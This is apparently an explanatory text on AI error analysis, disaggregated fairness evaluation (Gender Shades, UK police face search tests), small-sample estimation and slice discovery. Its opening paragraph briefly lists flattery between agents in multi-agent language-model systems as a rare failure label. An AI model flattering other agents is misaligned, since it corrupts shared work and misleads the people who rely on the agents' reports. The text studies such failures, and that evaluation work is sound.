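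An analyst may be able to see the main kinds of failure in a small sample of transcripts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) repeatedly drew random samples from 3,211 failed transcripts that already had labels. Samples of 50 contained all 17 broader categories but on average only 81% of the 26 finest labels, and it took samples of 500 to reach 95%. The rare labels included flattery between agents and misreading a tool's output, which could matter a great deal in some applications. However, the experiment measured how soon known categories reappear, and a person starting without a list might overlook some of them.

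### Events, categories, failure modes and fixes

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, separate four things that discussions of error often run together. The clinic's software has an example of each:

| Level | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Failure events: single wrong outputs | The 100 misfiled messages |
| Categories: labels that researchers choose | "Negation", with 50 of the 100 |
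| Underlying failure modes: whatever makes the failures recur | Unknown; perhaps the software overlooks "not", or struggles with long messages |
| Fixes: changes that remove failures | More training examples with negations, or a nurse who checks such messages |

Arbuzov and colleagues treat categories as a rough stand-in for the underlying failure modes, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured how rough. This caution applies to every taxonomy in this section, even those with headings such as "root cause". Fei and colleagues trace most of their 45 patterns to a missing "metacognitive loop", meaning that agents lack a process for checking their work and acting on what they find. Their transcripts show the behaviour clearly, but do not establish whether it has a single source inside the models.

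The number of categories is a poor measure of how many ways a system can fail. ErrorMap produced 5 categories for MMLU-Pro and 17 for ErrorAtlas, and its designers had set a maximum of 25. The ranking of categories also depends on how errors are grouped. "Missing required element" is the largest category in ErrorAtlas, at 15.6%, but merging logical errors, incomplete reasoning and counting errors into one "reasoning" category would put that category first, at 18.8%.

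Comparing taxonomies is hard for a similar reason. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) matched its categories to those of MAST and found only an approximate fit. Three of MAST's failure modes, including loss of conversation history, assume that the agents share a process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own records.

A single fix can address several categories of error, so a team may need fewer fixes than its taxonomy has categories. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a model run Python code can prevent errors in arithmetic, unit conversion and counting.

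Trying a fix is also one way to test whether two error categories are really different, since they probably are if the fix works on one and fails on the other. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model wrote code to do its arithmetic. Its accuracy on word problems with large numbers rose from 20.1% to 61.5%, and most of the remaining errors were misunderstandings of the problem. In a 2024 study of debugging, showing models the results of running their code helped them repair syntax errors but not logic errors.

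## Comparing performance across chosen groups

An error taxonomy describes how a system fails, but not which people the failures affect. To find that out, the clinic has to count errors separately for each group of patients. Its software misfiled 40 of the 800 messages from fluent writers, an error rate of 5%, and 60 of the 200 from people writing in a second language, an error rate of 30%. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of the messages:

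0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 4% + 6% = 10%.

Fluent writers have four times the weight, so the overall error rate is much closer to theirs. It can fall while the smaller group's error rate rises. If an update cut the error rate to 2% for fluent writers and raised it to 40% for second-language writers, the overall rate would fall to 9.6%.

The arithmetic of a disaggregated analysis is simple, but *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) argues that the conclusions depend on many choices: who runs the test, which groups to compare, which part of the system to examine, which data to use, how to measure errors and how to report them.

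### Missed cases and false alarms

The choice of error measure can determine which group appears worse off. At the clinic, a missed case (or false negative) is an urgent message that the software files as something else. A false alarm (or false positive) is a message that it wrongly files as urgent. The clinic's confusion matrix contained 20 missed cases among 150 urgent messages and 22 false alarms among the other 850. Suppose they were divided like this:

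| | Fluent writers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages missed | 8 of 120 (6.7%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| False alarms among other messages | 20 of 680 (2.9%) | 2 of 170 (1.2%) |

The software misses 40% of urgent messages from second-language writers, but someone who looked only at false alarms would conclude that it works better for this group.

The two kinds of mistake often harm different people. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a workplace door that opens when it recognises an employee's face. A false match lets a stranger in, which mainly harms the employer, while a missed match locks an employee out.

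Presentation also affects how large a gap looks. If a system fails to recognise 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the difference is nine percentage points, but the failure is ten times as likely for non-binary people. Readers tend to see accuracies in the high nineties as similar, even when one system makes twice as many errors as another. Error rates make such differences easier to see.

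### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They audited products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017.

Existing datasets contained too few people with darker skin. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

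Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportions of women in parliament and their range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. The researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the dataset.

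These were the error rates:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
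| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Each group's error rate is best read as the share of that group's faces that the program misclassified, because the group figures average to the overall figure only under that reading. The paper instead defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" classifications that were wrong.

Separate breakdowns by gender and by skin type would not have shown the main finding, that errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but almost all of those errors involved women, and its error rate was slightly lower for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned men. Adding the separate effects of gender and skin type would also have underestimated the error rate for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate was 0% for lighter-skinned men,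 6.0% for darker-skinned men and 1.7% for lighter-skinned women. Adding the two increases gives 7.7%, but the actual rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8%.

Groups defined by two or more characteristics at once are called intersectional. The term comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that the experiences of Black women differ from those of women in general and of Black people in general. Each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group, which limits how many characteristics can be combined in practice.

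The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so the researchers also analyzed the South African portraits separately, which were more consistent. Error rates there were 23.8 to 36.0% for darker-skinned women and at most 1.6% for lighter-skinned men. Differences between the countries' photographs therefore cannot fully explain the gap.

### The re-audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++, and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had higher error rates for this group, at 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests that publicly naming the original three companies put pressure on them to improve, though nobody had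 measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier performance.

IBM had published a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5%. It had counted only the guesses in which its software was more than 99% confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every guess.

Software for matching faces still made more errors for some groups after software for guessing gender had improved. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST's 2026 tests of such software still show differences between groups.

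### Who runs the test, and on what

Outsiders have carried out many of the best-known comparisons. Barocas and colleagues point out that outsiders' independence may make their results more credible, but outsiders usually have less money than the developer. Developers can test a product before release and examine each component, but they seldom publish the results.

Testing only one component of a system can miss failures in another. Face-recognition software has to find a face in a picture before it can identify the person. An evaluator who uses only pictures in which the software has found a face will not notice if it misses faces from some groups more often than others. Raji and Buolamwini left undetected faces out of their error rates, so their figures do not cover such failures.

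An outsider can sometimes work out from a system's outputs alone which component is responsible for a performance gap. Researchers who tested five commercial speech-recognition systems found far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. They also compared speakers saying the same words, which made it fairly safe to attribute the gap to the component that processes sound rather than the one that predicts which words go together.

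Every source of test data has drawbacks. An existing dataset is cheap but may contain too few people from the relevant groups, as IJB-A did. Pictures from the web can fill that gap but may not resemble those the system will receive. For example, a shop that counts customers with a wall-mounted camera would learn little from testing on well-lit portraits. Records from the system's use are realistic but often lack information about group membership. Recruiting people for the test gives the evaluator the most control but costs the most.

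The measured gap between groups also depends on the test conditions. Poor lighting impairs face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test that uses only well-lit photographs will understate the gap. Testing in a range of lighting avoids this but requires enough photographs of each group in each kind of light.

Evaluators must also decide how to define the groups. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type because racial categories vary between countries and people in one category can have very different skin tones. Their results therefore apply only indirectly to race. They also labelled everyone male or female, as the products did. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes later research which found that commercial services did worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people.

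### What group data costs the people described

The clinic can compare its two groups only if it knows which patients write in a second language. It could ask them, though some might not want to say, or it could guess from their writing. A guess would put fluent writers who type carelessly in the wrong group. Barocas and colleagues add that inferring someone's race or gender can impose a label that the person rejects.

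Consent is another problem, because the licence on an online photograph usually comes from the photographer, not the person in the picture. After Gender Shades, IBM built a more varied dataset of faces from Flickr photographs, whose subjects had not agreed to this use. Evaluators can instead recruit and pay participants, but this places an extra burden on people in groups that are already disadvantaged.

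Some people may not want the evaluation to happen. A dataset that records group membership can help someone build a system that harms the group, and people who regard face recognition as a threat may not want it to work better on them. Buolamwini and Gebru restricted their photographs to non-commercial research to reduce the risk of misuse. As a result, companies that want to run the same test on their own products have to recreate the dataset, which they cannot do exactly.

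### A test of police face searches

Recent tests in Britain show that the choice of measure still matters. Police there use software to compare a photograph of an unknown person with about 19 million pictures of people in custody. The software gives each possible match a similarity score and can discard those below a threshold. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that a single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups.

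The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the police software, made by Cognitec, with photographs of 401 volunteers (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody pictures, which had equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. In some searches the database included the volunteer's picture, and finding it counted as a hit. In the others the picture was absent, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match.

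| Group | False matches, threshold 0.8 | Hits, threshold 0.8 | Hits, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, hit rates were almost equal across groups, but searches for Black women produced false matches far more often than the average of 2.7%. At 0.9, no group had false matches, and Black men had the lowest hit rate. The difference in hit rate between Black men and Black women at that threshold was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), but the differences between the three ethnic groups were.

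A false match can bring an innocent person in the database under suspicion, so the laboratory also estimated who those people would be. This depends partly on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, that share fell to 9%, while the share of White men rose from 4% to 29%. The share of Black women fell only because the police arrest relatively few of them. A search for a Black woman was still just as likely to produce a false match.

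The laboratory ran the same test on a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the algorithm made no errors for any group. Differences between groups appeared only outside that range. However, the photographs were generally good, so this result does not rule out differences on blurred images from security cameras.

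A fairer setting may also be less attractive to users. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

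### Model cards and the difficulties of practice

Others can use a disaggregated analysis only if they can see its results. The UK's data-protection regulator learned of the bias in the police software only in late 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator said it was disappointed not to have been told earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

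In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard format for such results called the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model. It describes the model's intended uses, test data, measures and thresholds, and gives results for each group and for intersectional groups. A card for the clinic's software would report missed urgent messages and false alarms separately for fluent and second-language writers, and explain how the clinic decided who belonged in each group.

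A report can be accurate but too vague to show the size of a problem. The British government's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test said that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. It gave no error rate for any group, and said only that the algorithm was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances". The figure of 9.9% for Black women appeared only in the full report.

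In a 2022 study, Michael Madaio and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners had trouble choosing performance measures, deciding which groups to focus on, and collecting suitable data. They had little contact with the people their systems affected, and business pressures led them to prioritise customers over marginalised groups.

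### Language models compared by task

People use general-purpose language models for so many tasks that the mix of tasks can affect a comparison as much as the mix of users. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined this on LMArena, a website where users see responses from two models side by side and vote for the better one. They analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They used language models and a clustering algorithm to sort users' requests by topic, then corrected the categories by hand.

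About 30% of the requests concerned programming and software development, so these requests strongly influence the overall ranking. To see how much the ranking depended on topic, Jung and colleagues ranked the models again within each of 53 categories. They compared each new ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

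| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | Over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front-end programming | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. Someone who relied on the overall ranking to choose a model for either task could have overlooked the most suitable candidates.

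The votes measure what users prefer, which is not always what is correct. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check the responses to mathematical questions with definite answers. When only one of the two responses was correct, users who picked a winner chose the correct one 74% of the time. Even when both were correct, users picked a winner in 56% of cases, perhaps because they preferred one style of explanation.

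Jung and colleagues also built an interface that lets people select categories and set the weight of each. A clinic could use it to exclude programming and give more weight to medical questions, but it would still need its own labelled messages to measure how often a model misses an urgent one.

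## Small groups and groups nobody named in advance

The clinic's software misfiled 60 of the 200 messages from second-language writers, an error rate of 30% with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 36%. If the clinic had only 20 such messages and the software had misfiled 6, the error rate would still be 30%, but the interval would run from about 10% to 50%. The software might then be no worse for this group than overall, or it might misfile half of their messages. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many messages.

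The usual approximation fails when there are very few errors. If the software made no errors on 20 messages, the formula would give an interval of zero width, implying that the true error rate is exactly zero. But software with a true error rate of 10% would get all 20 right about 12% of the time. An exact calculation gives an interval from 0 to about 17%.

Groups shrink quickly when an analyst combines attributes. Only 40 of the 200 second-language messages contain a negation. The software misfiled 20 of those 40, an error rate of 50%, with an interval from about 35% to 65%. Dividing the 40 messages by sex and four age bands would leave an average of five in each group. Gender Shades combined only two attributes, and even that required a purpose-built set of portraits. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, examines one attribute at a time because combining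 them all leaves too few cases in each group.

### Estimating an error rate from few labels

Checking whether the software filed a message correctly takes a clinician's time, so the clinic may check only a sample from each group. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) compares several ways of estimating each group's rate from such a sample. The simplest is the sample mean, here the share of checked messages that the software misfiled. It is right on average if the clinic chose the messages at random, but it can be far off for a small group.

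A model judge can help because it can score every message, including those that no clinician has checked. Suppose the judge flags 20% of all second-language messages as misfiled. Clinicians check a random 20 of these messages and find 6 errors (30%), while the judge flags 5 of the same 20 (25%). The sample seems to contain more errors than the group as a whole, so the clinic can lower its estimate:

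30% + (20% − 25%) = 25%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. A judge that flags too many messages does so in both the sample and the whole group, so the excess cancels out and the estimate stays right on average. The method adds more precision when the judge agrees more often with the clinicians. If they disagree about 3 of the 20 messages, the interval runs from about 8% to 42%, only slightly narrower than before.

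A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the sample mean. A tuned version of the method therefore multiplies the correction in brackets by a number λ, found by regressing the clinicians' labels on the judge's scores. If the scores predict the labels badly, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the sample mean.

These methods estimate each group's rate mainly from its own checked cases. Shrinkage also uses what the other groups suggest. It takes a weighted average of the group's own estimate and the rate that an analyst would expect for such a group:

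shrunken estimate = γ × own estimate + (1 − γ) × expected rate, where γ = *s*² / (*s*² + *d*).

Here *s*² is the variance of the groups' true rates around the expected rate, and *d* is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate. Suppose the estimate is 30%, the expected rate is 10% and *s*² is 0.0025, so that true rates typically differ from the expected rate by about five percentage points. Then *d* is 0.3 × 0.7 divided by the number of cases.

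| Cases checked | Sampling variance *d* | Weight γ | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.19 | 14% |
| 200 | 0.00105 | 0.70 | 24% |

A group's estimate mostly reflects the expected rate when the group has 20 cases, and mostly reflects the group's own data when it has 200. Statisticians have used this model since 1979, when Fay and Herriot applied it to incomes in small places. Kawano and colleagues combine it with the judge by shrinking the tuned estimate, instead of the sample mean, toward the expected rate. They also use the judge's average score for a group to help set that group's expected rate.

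### Results on two datasets

Kawano and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets in which every outcome was already known, so they could draw a small random sample 100 times and compare the estimates with the truth.

One dataset contained the answers of Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, to 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. Each sample included 10% of the questions, or about 27 per type. The researchers used results from earlier models in place of a judge. Whether one mathematics model had answered the question correctly was a weak predictor, and the share of all earlier models that had was a strong one. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) of the estimated accuracies, in percentage points.

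| Method | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version with shrinkage | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| The same, borrowing most from types in the same benchmark | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Without tuning, the weak predictor made the estimates worse overall. Shrinking every type of question towards one common average barely improved on the sample mean. The largest gains generally came from using the earlier models' results to set a separate expected rate for each type. A clinic with no such information about its groups can therefore expect less benefit from shrinkage.

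The other dataset, PRISM, contains 68,371 responses from 21 language models, which users had rated from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues divided the responses into 63 groups by model and type of conversation, and again sampled 10%. The judge was a language model whose scores correlated only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with group averages. The typical error fell from 2.5 points with the sample mean to 1.5 with shrinkage that used the judge's scores and facts about the conversation, such as the length of the response. Borrowing most from related groups helped when the judge's scores were the only extra data, but made the estimates slightly worse once those facts were included.

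Since the best method varies, an analyst needs a way to choose one without knowing the true rates. The usual approach is cross-validation, which estimates the rates from part of the sample and compares them with the rates in the held-out rest. But the held-out part is small and noisy. On PRISM, ordinary cross-validation chose good methods, but its error estimates were four times as large as the real errors. Kawano and colleagues derived a correction for that noise, and with it the estimates were only 7% too large.

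### What shrinkage can hide

Shrinkage reduces the overall error of the estimates across groups, but it can misrepresent a group that really is unusual. If the true error rate in a group with 20 checked messages is 30%, the clinic in the example will report about 14% on average. The model assumes that groups typically lie within a few five-point steps of the expected rate. This group is four steps, or 20 points, away, so the model attributes most of the gap to chance.

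In the benchmark study, between 93% and 95% of the published intervals contained the true value, but this is an average over all groups, and the intervals for a few unusual groups could miss it much more often. On PRISM, the groups with the fewest cases also had the lowest satisfaction. Kawano and colleagues point out that shrinkage therefore adds precision where monitoring may matter most, but it also changes the estimates for these groups the most. A clinic that publishes shrunken estimates should print the unshrunken rate and the number of cases beside them.

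### Complaints and flagged cases

All of these methods assume that the clinic checks a random sample, or at least knows each message's chance of selection. In practice, people often review cases that users complained about or a filter flagged. Suppose fluent writers complain about half of the software's 40 errors on their messages, while second-language writers complain about a tenth of the 60 errors on theirs. The clinic would receive 20 complaints about the 800 messages from fluent writers and 6 about the 200 from second-language writers. The error rates based on complaints would be 2.5% and 3%, while the real rates are 5% and 30%.

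Collecting more cases of this kind does not help. Kawano and colleagues drew samples from PRISM in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the bias stayed about the same, but the intervals narrowed around the wrong value and so contained the true value less often. Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem, because the judge's mistakes on the selected cases may differ from its mistakes on the rest.

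Complaints can still supply examples for error analysis, but the clinic needs a random sample, even a small one, to estimate rates.

### Hidden stratification

The methods described so far require a list of groups, but a system may fail on a kind of input that nobody thought to record. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples was a program that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They measured its performance with the AUC, the probability that the program gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

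The overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who read the missed cases noticed that many of them showed no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat pneumothorax. Once drains were labelled, the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The program therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients already receiving treatment.

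Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such subgroups. An expert can list them in advance and label the test set accordingly. Labelling showed that a program which detected 98.1% of hip fractures found only 90.0% of the subtle ones, but this method cannot reveal subgroups the expert didn't think of. Reading the errors can reveal unexpected subgroups, as it did with the chest drains, but rare ones are easy to miss. An algorithm can also group similar cases, and researchers can then look for groups with many errors. A simple clustering algorithm produced a high-error cluster of pneumothorax cases in which 17% had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On a dataset of bone X-rays, however, it barely separated the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

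### Searching for slices

Researchers now call the automated version of this work slice discovery. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state the aim formally. Given a fixed model and labelled data that it was not trained on, find a subset for which

average error in the subset > average error overall + ε,

where ε is a margin that the analyst sets. The subset must also be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person can describe. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because the clinic's 100 misfiled messages form a subset with an error rate of 100%. With a margin of ten points, "messages containing a negation" qualifies, since its error rate is 25% and the overall rate is 10%. *EvalTree* describes the weaknesses of language models in a similar way: *EvalTree* (2025) defines a model's weakness profile as a set of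 descriptions in ordinary language, each naming a capability.

If the data already include attributes, an algorithm can try combinations of them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten attributes with four values each give 40 slices defined by one attribute, 720 defined by two and 7,680 defined by three. Adding a condition can never make a slice larger, so once a slice has fewer than ten cases, the algorithm in *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) can skip every narrower slice inside it. This made the search 510 times as fast as trying every combination.

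HiBug2 also creates its own attributes. A model that can interpret images proposes properties that might matter, such as the background or the lighting, and tags every picture with them. Chen and colleagues found about 500 error slices for CLIP, a widely used model that relates images to text. A minimum of ten cases per slice is low, though. If every message had a 10% chance of an error, about 7% of ten-message slices would still have an error rate of at least 30%, so a search through 1,000 slices would turn up about 70 of these by chance.

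Hospital images often lack basic information about the patient or the equipment. Li and colleagues train models to infer these attributes from the image, then use a small labelled set to correct the models' confidence estimates. The resulting groups matched known sources of failure more closely than groups found by clustering did. Retraining with these groups raised accuracy for the worst-served group in 14 of 15 comparisons, but sometimes lowered average accuracy. Mistakes in the inferred attributes still put some patients in the wrong group.

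### Clustering learned representations

Clustering does not require any attributes. A neural network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs usually get similar numbers. An algorithm can therefore look for clusters of similar inputs with many errors, much as ProbeLLM does with the failures of language models. Domino, a well-known method, uses representations from CLIP and groups images that look alike and that the tested model classified in similar ways.

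*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of Domino to programs that detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and cancer in pictures of skin. It used one set of images to form 15 groups and another to measure accuracy. For the X-rays, most groups had about 90% accuracy, but the method consistently found some below 60%. Grouping patients by recorded attributes such as sex and age revealed no group that low.

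The most extreme group in the skin data had an accuracy of 5%. It contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, so at least 680 of the errors must have been false alarms. This group may reveal less about the images than it seems to, because the algorithm gave a lot of weight to the program's predictions. In a dataset where cancer is rare, almost any group of lesions that a program calls malignant will consist mainly of false alarms. To learn something new, the clinic would need to know what these lesions had in common besides the wrong label.

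A representation may also leave out the property that causes the errors, because training teaches a network to ignore details that seem irrelevant to its task. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) therefore group X-rays by how much of each is broad shading and how much is fine detail, calculated directly from the image. These amounts can reflect sharpness, noise and the type of machine. They then compare the resulting clusters with random ones of the same sizes and with the same proportions of patients with the condition.

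Performance varied more between the real clusters than between the random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much. The random clusters are a necessary comparison because small groups differ from one another even when they are chosen at random. But neither the patients' characteristics nor anything visible in the images obviously explained the differences in performance. A hospital could use such clusters to identify X-rays that need a second look, but it would not know what to fix.

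Newer methods recover known weak slices more often. Yu and colleagues search directly for subsets that have many errors and whose members are close neighbours in the representation. They tested this on a benchmark of models with known weak slices and counted how many of the top ten cases in each discovered slice belonged to a known weak slice.

| Method | Slices with a misleading correlation | Rare slices | Slices with wrong labels |
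|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Yu and colleagues | 47% | 61% | 61% |

When a misleading correlation had caused the known weakness, around half of the most typical cases in a slice were not examples of that weakness, even with the best method.

### Descriptions first, tests afterwards

People or language models still have to describe a cluster after it is found. Another approach is to write the descriptions first and then test them. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs that locate objects in pictures. A language model uses general knowledge and captions of the images to propose conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". A second model scores every object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more common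 as the score rises.

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark for this task. Three researchers defined 42 kinds of failure from the errors of five vision models, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the object-location part, 73% of the method's top ten cases in a slice were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The benchmark is easier than real data because its creators removed all errors that did not fit one of their definitions. The method's main test checks many short ranges of the score and keeps the steepest rise in errors, which could be due to chance.

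A description, like an error category, can fit the errors and still suggest the wrong cause. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that explanations from a separate language model are not connected to how the tested model reached its decision. Their method works only with models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use those concepts to predict the diagnosis. The method can change a predicted concept and measure the effect on the diagnosis, but this requires access to the model's inner workings.

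### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Developers of these methods have often judged a slice by whether its contents look alike. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether that is enough. They showed 15 computer science students slices of photographs, some produced by Domino or PlaneSpot and others random collections of errors. For each slice, the students described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected more images matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

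Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for slices from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images in a discovered slice fitted the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for discovered slices in general. Three students saw each slice, and for 75% of slices at least one described a different group from the others.

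A coherent slice can mislead because the algorithm selects for errors. Suppose the clinic received 100 messages about rashes and the software misfiled 12 of them, which is close to its average error rate. An algorithm could group those 12 with 3 correctly filed ones, producing a cluster with an error rate of 80%. A reader who saw only that cluster would conclude that the software cannot handle messages about rashes. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends finding every case that fits the cluster's description, including those the model got right, and treating them as a new slice.

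Human checks can also come earlier. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) have a person confirm whether cases belong to a slice, starting with those the algorithm classifies with the least certainty. After 250 labels, 2% of those available, the method identified with 85.8% accuracy which comments in an online collection had drawn a "disagree" reaction. People had already defined the slices, so the experiment shows that a few labels can be enough to identify a suspected slice, but not whether the method would find an unsuspected one. Accuracy also overstates performance on small slices, because a program that always answered "no" would score well.

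### Why a discovered slice needs fresh data

A search compares many slices and picks the one with the worst results. Those results are usually due partly to a real weakness and partly to bad luck in this particular sample. The weakness will reappear in new data, generally without the bad luck, so measuring the slice on the data used to find it exaggerates the problem.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show with Claude Haiku 4.5 how a large gap in error rate found by searching many properties can shrink on new questions. Before looking at the errors, they split each set of questions in two. They searched one part for properties that went with errors and checked the findings on the other. One analysis tested 34 properties on a sample from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. For 20 of them, error rates differed by at least ten points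 between questions with and without the property. Only one of those 20 gaps was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 34 tests. That gap was 36 points in the part they searched and 5 points in the other.

Real effects can also look too large at first. In an experiment the researchers designed, the model had to find a code in a set of tables. Some questions required one lookup and others three. The error rate for three-lookup questions was 67 percentage points higher than for one-lookup questions in the searched half of the data, and 48 points higher in the fresh half.

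An algorithm that searches combinations of properties will nearly always return some group. SliceLine, a search tool from 2021, found groups with error rates of 85 to 93% in the LongBench v2 sample, where the overall rate was 51%. Repantis and colleagues tested 41 individual properties of the same questions with their own procedure, JANUS, and confirmed none. JANUS shuffles the properties among the questions to see how large a gap chance can produce. If the real gap is larger, it must also be at least ten points, in the same direction, on the fresh data.

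Repantis and colleagues also tested how often JANUS selects false patterns by shuffling the LongBench v2 errors at random, which made every pattern false by construction. JANUS selected at least one pattern in 23% of these trials, and the check on fresh data reduced this to 8.5%. The older Benjamini–Hochberg correction did better, at 4.6% before the check and 1.4% after it. An analyst can therefore get most of the protection from a standard correction and a second sample, without the new procedure.

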